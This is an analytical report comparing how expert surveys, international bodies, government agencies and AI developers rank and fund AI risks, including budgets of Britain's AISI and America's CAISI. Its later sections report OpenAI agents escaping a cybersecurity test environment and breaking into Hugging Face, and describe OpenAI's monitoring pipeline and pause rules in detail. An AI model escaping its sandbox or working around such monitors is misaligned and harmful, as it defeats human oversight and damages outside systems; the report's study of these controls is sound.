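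### Deaths, dollars and specialists

The severity scale treats a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion as the same level of harm, which works out at $100,000 a death. The loss would be less than a thousandth of the world's annual economic output, and most people would regard the deaths as far worse. The scale's treatment of privacy is odder still, since it puts a data breach affecting just over a million people on the same level as an event that kills hundreds of thousands. The 21.5% is therefore the experts' probability that dangerous capabilities will reach level 5 in some way, not that they will kill a million people, and readers cannot tell which way each expert had in mind.

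Losses could also reach $100 billion gradually, without anything that looks like a catastrophe. One expert on discrimination wrote that pragmatic measures would struggle to keep its cost under $20 billion a year, which adds up to $100 billion over five years. Another expert might picture a single event and give a much lower figure, even if the two agreed about what would happen.

Saeri and colleagues reply that they needed a common scale to compare different kinds of harm, and that they adapted theirs from existing frameworks and tested it on six people. After the test, they raised the threshold for a catastrophic loss from $10 billion because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The change left a gap between levels, so a $50 billion loss doesn't fit any of them. They concede that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to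 one million, and recommend a separate study to agree on a better scale.

This defence is reasonable, because a scale that measured only deaths would have excluded most of the 24 risks. Rating every kind of harm separately would have required 480 sets of percentages, instead of 48, from anyone who covered all the risks in both scenarios. Asking experts which kind of harm they had mainly considered would have improved the survey with less effort.

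It is also unclear how much risk AI adds. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk, not just AI. If they would barely change, AI might only have become associated with dangers that existed anyway. One of the Delphi experts raised a similar problem, using the example of a statistical test for kidney disease that works badly for some patients, whose insurance won't cover the costly blood test that is the alternative. It is unclear whether the harm is every death that follows from the faulty test, or only the additional deaths compared with not having it. Counting every death would give a higher priority to risks in fields where many people already die.

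Critics can fairly object that experts rated only the risks they knew, since people often study a danger because it worries them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and add that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts. They answer that generalists lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. If every specialist exaggerated by the same amount, the probabilities would be too high but the ranking would still be right, though there is no particular reason to expect the exaggeration to be equal. The question about top concerns is a useful check, and three of the top five risks by severity (dangerous capabilities, weapons and power centralisation) are also among the top five concerns.

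Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues report that earlier tournaments put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but used a stricter definition of catastrophe, for example 800 million deaths instead of one million. The stricter definition could account for the whole gap. If a disaster 800 times as large were 800 times less likely, the Delphi figure of 21.5% would become about 0.03%, which is within the tournaments' range. Nobody knows whether probability falls that steeply with size, so the tournaments neither refute nor support the Delphi figures.

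Saeri and colleagues add that their figures are within a factor of ten of those from forecasting platforms. This is weak support, because by that standard estimates of 2% and 20% would count as agreeing. They also acknowledge that domain experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) do. The Delphi study is therefore more useful for comparing AI risks than for deciding how much a country should spend on them in total.

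That is also a reason to be cautious about a claim on the team's website. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* calls a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable" under most established frameworks for governing risk. The paper supports this with guidelines, including American dam safety rules. But a dam engineer estimates the chance that a particular structure will fail, whereas the Delphi figures are averages of opinions about ten kinds of harm. Elsewhere in the paper, Saeri and colleagues more modestly describe 10% as a reference level and warn that small changes to the scale could move some risks across it.

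### Rankings by the OECD and the World Economic Forum

Two years earlier, a group of experts convened by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had chosen ten priority risks without publishing such detailed probability estimates. The group had more than 65 members, according to the notes of its June 2024 meeting (OECD, 2024). Its co-chairs were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein of the German Federal Chancellery. The group identified 38 risks through research, discussion and a survey of its members, then prepared a report on the ten it considered most important.

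The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (November 2024) narrows 38 risks to ten priorities, ranking them by scope. The priorities include sophisticated cyberattacks, manipulation and fraud that harm democracy, concentration of power, incidents in critical systems, and worsening inequality and poverty.

The selection also reflects the group's task, as members agreed to concentrate on the future and leave present problems to other OECD groups. They disagreed about artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks). Some wanted a separate programme of work on it, while others thought it already received too much attention. One member proposed starting with the risks that had the most evidence and the largest effects. The OECD also planned a forecasting exercise to estimate the probabilities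 of the group's risks and compare experts' forecasts with those of superforecasters. This would have addressed one of the main doubts about the later Delphi study.

The World Economic Forum, which brings together business and political leaders, runs a survey of risks that includes AI alongside wars, recessions and extreme weather. Its *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks the risks over three periods. The Forum says more than 1,300 people responded to the survey, which covered 33 risks.

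| Risk | Rank for 2026 | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 8 | 30 | 5 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Cyber insecurity | 9 | 6 | 8 |

AI moves from eighth to 30th to fifth partly because the question changed. For 2026, respondents each picked one top risk, and 4% of them, or roughly 50 people, picked AI. The other two columns rank risks by a severity score. A small group of very worried people can lift a risk into the top ten under the first method, but has less effect on a score to which everyone contributes.

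The World Economic Forum suggests that AI risks ranked 30th in the shorter-term forecast because respondents may see them as fairly distant, or as part of more current risks such as war and disinformation. The first explanation fits their rise to fifth place in the ten-year forecast. If the second is right, 30th place understates concern about AI, since someone worried about AI-generated propaganda could record it under misinformation. The ten-year forecast is more relevant to anything slow to build, such as a laboratory for testing models.

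### Present harm and possible catastrophe

The World Internet Conference's November 2026 report describes evidence and severity in words, and does not combine present and future harm in one score. Its judgements are based on model tests, incident records and expert opinion. Its writers come from Renmin University of China, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the conference itself. Many others contributed or commented, including staff of Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent.

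| Area of risk | Evidence | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Many incidents, with rapid growth | Substantial harm already |
| Information integrity | False content still spreading, with unreliable detection | Substantial harm already, reaching more people |
| Critical systems | More high-risk uses, with rising risks of failure | Increasing harm, potentially significant |
| Social cognition and structure | Effects on work, education and thinking still emerging | Limited harm now, but accumulating |
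| Catastrophic and existential | Mainly capability tests and expert judgement | Some actual harm emerging, potentially severe |

The team names the first three areas as the most pressing at present, though not necessarily the most important over a longer period. For the fourth area, it cites research by the Bank of Korea, which found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of those lost jobs. The bank could not separate the effect of AI from other changes in hiring, so the harm from AI could be large or small. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students, those who had practised with an AI tutor that could supply answers later scored about 17% lower in exams without it than students who had never used one. The experiment is better evidence of cause, but it gives little evidence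 of how much damage such tools do across a country.

The World Internet Conference's team says that the likelihood and triggers of catastrophic risks remain uncertain. Readers can therefore see that fraud is more pressing now and that loss of control might be the larger problem later. The Delphi study's mean severity score hides this difference, because a risk certain to do substantial harm and a risk equally likely to do minor or severe harm would both score 3. But a budget office cannot weigh the two problems using words such as "substantial" and "potentially severe". The team also leaves out military uses, so its table omits autonomous weapons, which the Delphi study includes.

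### Where the rankings agree

Cyberattacks are the clearest point of agreement. Together with weapons, they rank in the Delphi top five by severity and first among the experts' concerns. The OECD group made them a priority, and the World Internet Conference's team counts them among the most pressing risks. Cyber insecurity is in the World Economic Forum's top ten for all three periods.

The four also agree that false or manipulated information is important, but they don't all cover the same problem. The Delphi study's fifth risk by severity is information that AI gets wrong by accident. The OECD group's priority concerned manipulation and fraud, and the World Economic Forum combined misinformation with disinformation. A chatbot that invents a drug dose and a government that runs a propaganda campaign need different remedies, so this agreement doesn't show which remedies to fund.

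Experts widely regard inequality and the concentration of power as longer-term risks. The OECD made both priorities, and experts in the Delphi study still put the probability of catastrophe from each above 10% even with mitigations. The World Economic Forum ranks inequality from all causes seventh over both two and ten years. The World Internet Conference's team classes effects on jobs and income distribution as harms that accumulate.

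The experts agree much less about loss of control. Misalignment is not among the Delphi study's top five risks by severity, but it would be if the risks were ranked by probability of catastrophe. OECD group members could not agree on how much attention to give artificial general intelligence, and the World Economic Forum's survey has only a general category for adverse outcomes of AI.

These four rankings are not independent of one another. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-led the World Internet Conference's report, also co-authored the Delphi study, as did two of the report's other contributors, Tom David and Malcolm Murray. Experts also read much of the same research and news. Their agreement on cyberattacks is more convincing because incident records and tests of models also support it, whereas the rankings of concentration of power rest much more on judgement.

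## How government agencies assess and fund work on AI risks

In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required the US agencies that oversee critical infrastructure, such as power, water and finance, to assess the risks of using AI in their sectors. The agencies had to submit their first assessments to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) within 90 days and repeat them every year. Nine agencies delivered 17 assessments, covering 16 sectors and one subsector.

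### The audit of 17 assessments

In *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (December 2024), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked all 17 assessments for six activities it had derived from existing federal guidance.

| Activity | Assessments that did it fully | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the method | 15 | 2 in part |
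| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 | – |
| Identify the potential risks, including their likelihood and impact | 0 | 16 in part, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | None measured both probability and size of harm |
| Identify mitigations | 16 | 1 not at all |
| Match mitigations to risks | 0 | 7 in part, 10 not at all |

The agencies described what AI does and listed ways to make it safer, but they did not work out how much each risk mattered. Most of their assessments covered threats, weaknesses and impact, but only one gave the likelihood of a risk. DHS counted more than 150 beneficial uses of AI across the assessments.

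GAO, like NIST, bases the level of risk on both probability and impact. An agency that knows only the impacts has no good way to decide which risk to mitigate. Suppose a water agency believes that an AI-written phishing email could cause $10 million of damage and a faulty control model $50 million, and that it can afford to halve only one of these risks. It should choose the control model if the two are equally likely, but the phishing email if that is more than five times as likely.

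The missing risk levels therefore partly explain the last row of the table. An agency can write down which danger a measure is meant to reduce without knowing any probabilities. One assessment mentioned multiple strategies for keeping networks reliable but never said what they were, and better estimates would not have fixed that omission. GAO's summary says that no agency fully matched mitigations to risks because none had evaluated the level of risk, but the body of the audit calls the lack of evaluation "a contributing factor".

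The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline, rapid changes in AI, and a lack of data on its uses and risks. These are reasonable excuses for poor estimates but less convincing ones for giving none, since an agency could have written "between 1% and 20% a year" and explained why the range was wide.

The template was probably a large part of the problem. Most agencies said they had followed one from DHS that left out likelihood, the level of risk, and the matching of mitigations to risks, which are the same areas where the assessments failed. The agencies mostly answered the questions they were given, so a better template might have produced better assessments at little cost. But it would not have supplied the missing data, and officials under pressure to fill in a likelihood box might have guessed.

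GAO did not say which findings applied to which sector, because the assessments may contain sensitive information. So outsiders can't tell whether the agency responsible for nuclear reactors did better than the one responsible for food.

### The recommendation after the order

GAO's only recommendation was that DHS quickly update its guidance and template to cover the gaps and share them with every agency. DHS agreed. It had already issued a new template in August 2024 that asked agencies to match mitigations to uses of AI and to consider percentages or rankings, but the template still did not fully cover likelihood. DHS promised further guidance by 31 March 2025. The second round of assessments was due at the end of January, so agencies would have had to write them before the complete guidance arrived.

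President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, including its instruction to produce an AI assessment each year. A separate 2021 law requires the agencies to assess risks to their sectors. They could include AI in those assessments, but the law does not single it out.

GAO still lists its recommendation as open. DHS attributes the delay to a pause in carrying out a 2024 presidential memorandum on critical infrastructure while the government reviews its preparedness policy. As of February 2026, DHS expected to finish by 31 March 2027, two years after its original date. GAO's follow-up does not record whether the agencies completed the second round of assessments.

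The body that coordinated the assessments, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), has also shrunk. When the White House proposed cutting its budget by a further $707 million, CISA had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, MeriTalk reported. The White House said the cut would return CISA to its core mission. These figures cover the whole agency, and it is unclear how many of the lost staff had worked on AI.

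### Britain's AI Security Institute

An agency can rank risks without scoring them, by choosing which ones its specialists study. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, explained in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, naming chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). AISI would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". Kyle also set up a new team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office.

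Kyle wrote that his department was handling those issues through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination. This division may be sensible, since a specialist in biological weapons may have little to contribute on biased hiring software. But Kyle gave no staffing or funding figures, so readers cannot tell from his letter whether the move left work on bias with more or fewer resources.

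The institute continued to work on the risk of losing control of AI, though the word "security" might suggest otherwise. Kyle warned that dangers could come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. In *Artificial Intelligence: National Security* (March 2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan said that AISI was studying both the abilities a model would need to evade human control and the tendency of models to take misaligned actions. AISI also supports outside research through the Alignment Project, a consortium that is distributing up to £27 million. That sum is the maximum for the whole consortium, not the British government's annual spending on the problem.

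AISI has grown to more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 of the most advanced models, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). Its published work includes a Frontier AI Trends Report. Narayan said in June 2026 that AISI had also run a large study of data poisoning, in which someone plants hidden behaviour in a model by tampering with its training data, and that its tests of AI agents had identified tens of thousands of vulnerabilities.

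These totals cover the whole institute and don't show how many of the 100 specialists work on weapons, crime or loss of control. The number of vulnerabilities found is a poor substitute for those staffing figures, because it would make a team that runs automated tests look far more important than one that runs slower studies. An automated test can find thousands of flaws in a week, while a single study of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory might take months.

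DSIT's measure of success is a poor fit for much of AISI's work. It lists AISI under the outcome "technology you can trust". The only key indicator for that outcome is the share of adults who report potentially harmful online content or behaviour in a four-week period, which would not change if a biological attack were prevented.

Testing a model does not guarantee that anyone acts on the results. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, complained in an exchange published by Westminster Brief that AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than three million sexualised images. This is a fair criticism of British policy, but less so of the institute, a research organisation. The mandatory pre-release checks she wanted would require legal powers as well as more testers.

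### America's CAISI

The United States made a similar change in June 2025, when the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The department called the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science" in the title of its announcement. NIST says CAISI later received seventeen tasks under the AI action plan, ranging from security research and national security evaluations to analysis of global competition in AI.

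A presentation by NIST (2026) in March gave CAISI five areas of focus:

- spreading AI through the US economy;
- shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI;
- tracking competition with China;
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI;
- protecting American AI from adversaries.

At least two of the five are about winning markets for American AI, a third is about a rival, and none names a particular harm to the public. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* is more specific. NIST requests money to test commercial systems for threats including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and to analyse the vulnerabilities of Chinese models. It does not mention discrimination or loss of control in justifying the request, although it is planning separate guidance on agents that act outside their assigned task.

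CAISI has had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, called the delay in replacing Fall dangerous. NIST's director took over temporarily. The administration later renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and in October it was planning to move three senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

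The centre has also stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). In June, Senator Budd (2026) had written to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop releasing its findings on frontier models. There may be good reasons to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a cyberattack could help an attacker. But the centre could still publish a list of the risks it has tested, without technical detail, which would let outsiders see its priorities while revealing little that an attacker could use.

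It is also unclear how much the centre's assessments affect decisions. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the centre as only peripherally involved when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Critics of the move to the White House fear that officials there could alter or mute the centre's findings, while supporters hope the move will bring more prominence and perhaps more money.

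### What the budgets reveal about priorities

CAISI's budget is small, and published figures differ depending on what they include.

| Figure | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Congress's allocation for 2026 | Up to $10 million | Federal Budget IQ |
| Funds for 2026, including part of a government loan | About $15 million | IFP |
| Existing base in the request for 2027 | $11 million | NIST |
| Total requested for 2027 | $27 million or $28 million | NIST; Gates and Szakal |
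| Estimated minimum for a limited but useful centre | $26 million | IFP |

Federal Budget IQ takes its figure from the explanatory statement for the 2026 spending bill, which set aside at least $55 million for all of NIST's research and measurement work on AI. IFP, a think tank, based its minimum on estimates of the staff, computing power and other costs that CAISI's tasks would require. The 2027 request would only just cover that minimum. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the request as $28 million rather than the formal $27 million, but the difference hardly matters here.

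Congress did not appear to have settled the question by the autumn. In June the House science committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law and authorise funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would not itself provide the money, because Congress appropriates funds in separate bills. In November the Associated Press still put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year.

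NIST would spend $11 million of the proposed $16 million increase on rapid testing of American and foreign systems for their performance, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. The other $5 million would fund research and published evaluations, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". The proposal divides the money by activity, so readers cannot calculate from it how much CAISI would spend on the risk of biological weapons as opposed to cyberattacks.

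Of the 34 new posts, two are for senior specialists in cyber offence, five for scientists who evaluate AI, and five for AI research scientists. No title mentions biology or chemistry. The titles don't show whether CAISI puts cyberattacks first, because the evaluation scientists could spend all their time on biological risks, and one of the two "physical scientists" could be a chemist.

NIST's target for the centre is a number of published reports. With the extra money, the centre would publish eight evaluations of frontier models in 2027 and 12 in 2031, compared with four and five without it. This target gives managers a reason to prefer tests that are quick to run and write up, whichever risk they concern. Eight reports on cyberattacks would meet it as well as eight on a mixture of risks. Tests that the centre runs but doesn't publish would not count.

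The request is more informative about how NIST ranks AI against its other work. The agency proposes raising its AI budget to $73 million while cutting biotechnology by $20.4 million and cybersecurity and privacy by $4.5 million. Nearly all of the AI increase would go to CAISI, leaving the rest of NIST's AI programme at about $46 million.

CAISI's allocation is about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to the Associated Press, which implies roughly $80 million for AISI. This difference doesn't show that British ministers regard AI as more dangerous, because other American agencies also work on these risks. Trump's June 2026 executive order on advanced AI gave instructions to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA. Intelligence agencies probably keep much of their spending on such work secret.

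The EU's AI Office is even harder to compare with either institute. It has to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so its staff count includes lawyers who review developers' documents but do no testing. It also has less freedom to drop a risk. Kyle could remove bias from AISI's remit with a letter, but developers that sign the Code of Practice commit to assessing four named risks, and the Office's staff have to read what they send.

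### The EPA's ranking of 31 problems

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) went further than any of these bodies and compared its priorities with its own estimates of risk. In 1986 its administrator, Lee Thomas, asked 75 of the agency's professionals to examine 31 environmental problems, according to the encyclopedia entry *Comparative Risk*. They considered four kinds of harm: cancer, other damage to health, damage to ecosystems, and effects on welfare such as poor visibility or acid rain damage to statues. EPA's resulting report, *Unfinished Business* (1987), has a separate technical report for each kind of harm, so the staff did not have to weigh one kind against another.

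EPA staff concluded that "EPA's priorities appear more closely aligned with public opinion than with our estimated risks". Opinion polls showed high public concern about chemical waste and low concern about indoor air pollution and global warming, but the staff rated the last two as relatively high risks. With hindsight, their view of global warming supports asking specialists to rank risks even when the data are poor.

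The agency was nervous about publishing the report. Davies's *Comparing Environmental Risks* describes a meeting early in 1987 at which someone suggested giving it to Congress in a plain brown wrapper, with no indication of who had written it. An agency that publishes such a ranking suggests that legislators may have funded the wrong things, and it depends on the same legislators for next year's budget. AI institutes that depend on annual funding have the same reason to leave their lists of risks unranked.

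In 1990 a committee of 39 experts from universities, state governments, industry and public interest groups reviewed the 1987 ranking, and EPA's Science Advisory Board published their conclusions as *Reducing Risk*. William Reilly, Thomas's successor, had asked them to compare the risks using newer data and to examine strategies for reducing the major ones. The second task was an important addition because the ranking had measured how large the problems were, but not how much the EPA could do about each.

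The two reports seem to have changed the debate about environmental policy more than they changed spending. One reason is that the agency did not control its own priorities. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*, blamed detailed instructions in statutes, political and public pressure, bureaucratic habits and poor data. Congress had written separate laws for different problems, and a staff report could not move money between their programmes. States had similar difficulties. In Maine, an advisory committee ranked indoor air pollution and radon among the highest risks and contaminated drinking water in the middle, but the state's budget followed public perception much more closely than the committee's ranking.

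The method also drew serious objections. EPA Journal (1991), the agency's own magazine, devoted an issue to whether comparative risk should set national priorities, and its editor asked whether the science was adequate. The Science Advisory Board's own report, *Reducing Risk*, included a finding on the problems of ranking risks. Politics worsened the dispute. According to Louisiana State University's introduction to *Unfinished Business*, campaigners who wanted to make cost-benefit analysis compulsory for every environmental rule later used the report as a "cudgel". Opponents of that requirement had good reason to distrust a ranking that campaigners could use to argue for weaker rules.

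The most damaging objection came from the EPA's staff, who wrote that it was "not necessarily inappropriate" for the agency to concentrate on many low-risk problems. Some of those problems may have been low-risk because of the agency's attention. Suppose that hazardous waste would cause 1,000 cases of cancer a year without the EPA's work and causes 50 with it, while indoor air pollution, which has no programme, causes 200. A ranking by present harm would put indoor air first. But if the agency moved the whole waste budget to indoor air, it could prevent at most 200 cases and would allow 950 more from waste. Moving a small part of the budget might still be sensible if losing a few waste-site inspectors would cause few extra cases.

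Agencies that rank AI risks by the number of incidents will underrate the risks that safeguards successfully reduce. If developers' controls stop novices from getting help with biological weapons, the number of incidents will stay near zero and the controls will look unnecessary. Agencies could avoid much of this problem by estimating each risk twice, once with the present safeguards and once without them. The difference would be a rough measure of how much the safeguards reduce the risk, and the estimate with safeguards would show how much harm remains to be prevented.

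Public opinion also deserves more weight than the EPA's comparison gave it. People may object more to a danger that a company imposes on them than to an equal one in their own homes, and a count of deaths doesn't capture that difference. Kyle defended AISI's new remit partly by saying that it matched "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute". In a democracy, public expectations are a legitimate reason to choose some risks over others, but they are a separate consideration from the size of the risks. The EPA's staff could see how far public opinion had diverged from the size of the risks only because they had estimated the risks separately. Neither Kyle's letter nor NIST's budget request contains such estimates for AI.

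## Where developers put staff and computing power

AI developers publish no equivalent of NIST's budget request. The evidence on whether they give more staff or computing power to the risks they rank highly comes from announcements, leaks, and events in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted their work after their models broke into real computer systems.

### The promise of 20%

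In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. Their plan depended on computing power: they wanted to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work.

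OpenAI's promise covered a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 and none of what it bought later. If the company's total doubled every year, the promised amount would be 2.5% of the total after three years.

The promise was also vague. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. The table takes three readings that the source thought possible and applies them to a company with 100 units of computing power in July 2023. The figures in the last row are one example of a slow start.

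| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A little at first, most of it in the last year | 1 | 2 | 2 | 15 |

If a team had received one unit after a year, it would be 19 units short under the first interpretation and on schedule under the last.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got anywhere near 20%. OpenAI reassessed the team's regular allocation each quarter, and the company's leaders routinely rejected requests for extra processors between those reviews. In May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had both left, OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, replied that OpenAI had to keep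 improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasised testing models under development more than theorising about future ones.

OpenAI did not offer Kahn a defence, but it has a partial one. It had said in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, so the company as a whole may have spent more on the problem than this team did, and the four years were not over. Neither point explains why its leaders kept refusing requests from a team so far below the promised level.

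Kahn's sources disagreed about the cause. Most said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then lost his influence in the company. Another said it had existed from the start. If the majority are right, the team's computing power depended more on having a senior advocate than on how dangerous OpenAI thought superintelligence was. The sources were anonymous, so their accounts are better evidence that the shortage existed than of anyone's motives.

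OpenAI also lost staff: about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and only about 16 of them remained by August 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those who had left, described it as "people sort of individually giving up". A company can therefore lose nearly half its specialists on a risk without deciding to give it lower priority.

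These events began five months before OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework. They suggest that a public promise can be worth little when nobody has defined it, but they don't show what effect a capability threshold would have had.

### An unmonitored test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was not monitoring the model involved. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, attributed this to OpenAI underestimating what the model could do.

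OpenAI had paid attention to cybersecurity in general. It was a Tracked Category, and since February OpenAI had treated its leading models as having High capability in it. OpenAI says it strengthened its cyber safeguards with every later launch. According to its later tests, the safeguards its products had at the time of the Hugging Face incident would have prevented it.

That claim is OpenAI's own. If it is true, the framework had directed resources fairly effectively to the area it named. But the agents escaped from a research test, and the framework required safeguards at that stage only for models rated Critical, a rating OpenAI had not yet given to any model.

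Before the incident, OpenAI had also concentrated its internal monitoring on the two kinds of activity it considered most dangerous: employees' use of its most advanced models, and large runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. It did not monitor every test in which a model could use tools. This was a sensible way to save computing power as long as the company could tell which models were dangerous, but Pachocki's explanation suggests that it couldn't, at least for this model.

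### What monitoring costs

After the incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which an advanced model could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It also required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model before Astra.

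The monitoring starts with simple detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word). If something looks wrong, they pass it to automated investigators, which use more computing power and check the model's reasoning and actions for signs of problems such as unauthorised access or data theft. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they don't, Fortune (2026) says the activity is paused automatically, but OpenAI says only that its teams are "expected to pause the activity".

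OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models it monitors. Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it because the 20% applies only to monitored models. If OpenAI used 100 units of computing power in a month, 30 of them to run monitored models, monitoring would take another 6 units, or 6% of the total. OpenAI has not published the share of its computing power that goes to monitored models, so nobody outside the company can work out the real figure.

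The two promises of 20% therefore measure different things, and the second is probably harder to evade. The superalignment team had to ask for processors every quarter, and managers could refuse. Under the 2026 rule, researchers who run a model must accept monitoring with it, and the amount of monitoring grows as they run more. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that people would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until training runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today. This gives even researchers who don't care about safety a reason to help get the safeguards working.

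Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called OpenAI's two-week pause a positive sign in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delay for a fixed period. Axios doubted that OpenAI or Anthropic could keep taking that time under market pressure. The pause is weak evidence either way, because OpenAI says the cost and delays were great but not how much revenue or research it gave up.

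### What Astra's Critical rating triggered

OpenAI was also dealing with Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that Astra might be rated Critical for cybersecurity, and it confirmed the rating on 1 September. In OpenAI's tests, experts had watched Astra find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turn them into a working attack on the computer running it.

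The suspected and then confirmed rating led to several measures:

- OpenAI stopped work on Astra that did not meet its strictest security requirements, and gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to the new, more secure systems.
- It began to monitor all internal use of Astra with tools, not only training and tests.
- It limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow.
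- It trained Astra to refuse more requests. In tests where people tried to get round the limits on cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- It extended monitoring for misaligned actions to customers' use of Astra with tools, "with significant compute cost", as OpenAI put it.
- It accepted more false alarms. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

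OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, announced the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The confirmed rating itself therefore seems to have delayed very little. Most of the delay came in the weeks when OpenAI only suspected that Astra had crossed the threshold. Acting on a suspicion is good practice, because a developer that waited for proof would be training a dangerous model without protection in the meantime. But anyone who compared OpenAI's spending just before and just after 1 September would wrongly conclude that the threshold had no effect.

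OpenAI published much more about Astra's cyber safeguards than about the resources behind them. It doesn't say how many people worked on the safeguards, or how many it moved from work on other risks.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

OpenAI reorganised its safety staff while it was using more computing power for safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed catastrophic risks. Senior staff in existing teams had reportedly taken over separate areas such as biological and cyber risk.

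An OpenAI spokesperson said "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and added that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating the original story and wrote that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by 18 August. Both sides agree that different leaders are now responsible for different risks, so the dispute is mainly about whether they still form a team.

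Brockman defended the restructuring as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. In July, OpenAI had given a similar reason for putting its safety teams under Glaese. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said safety staff should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches, Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reported.

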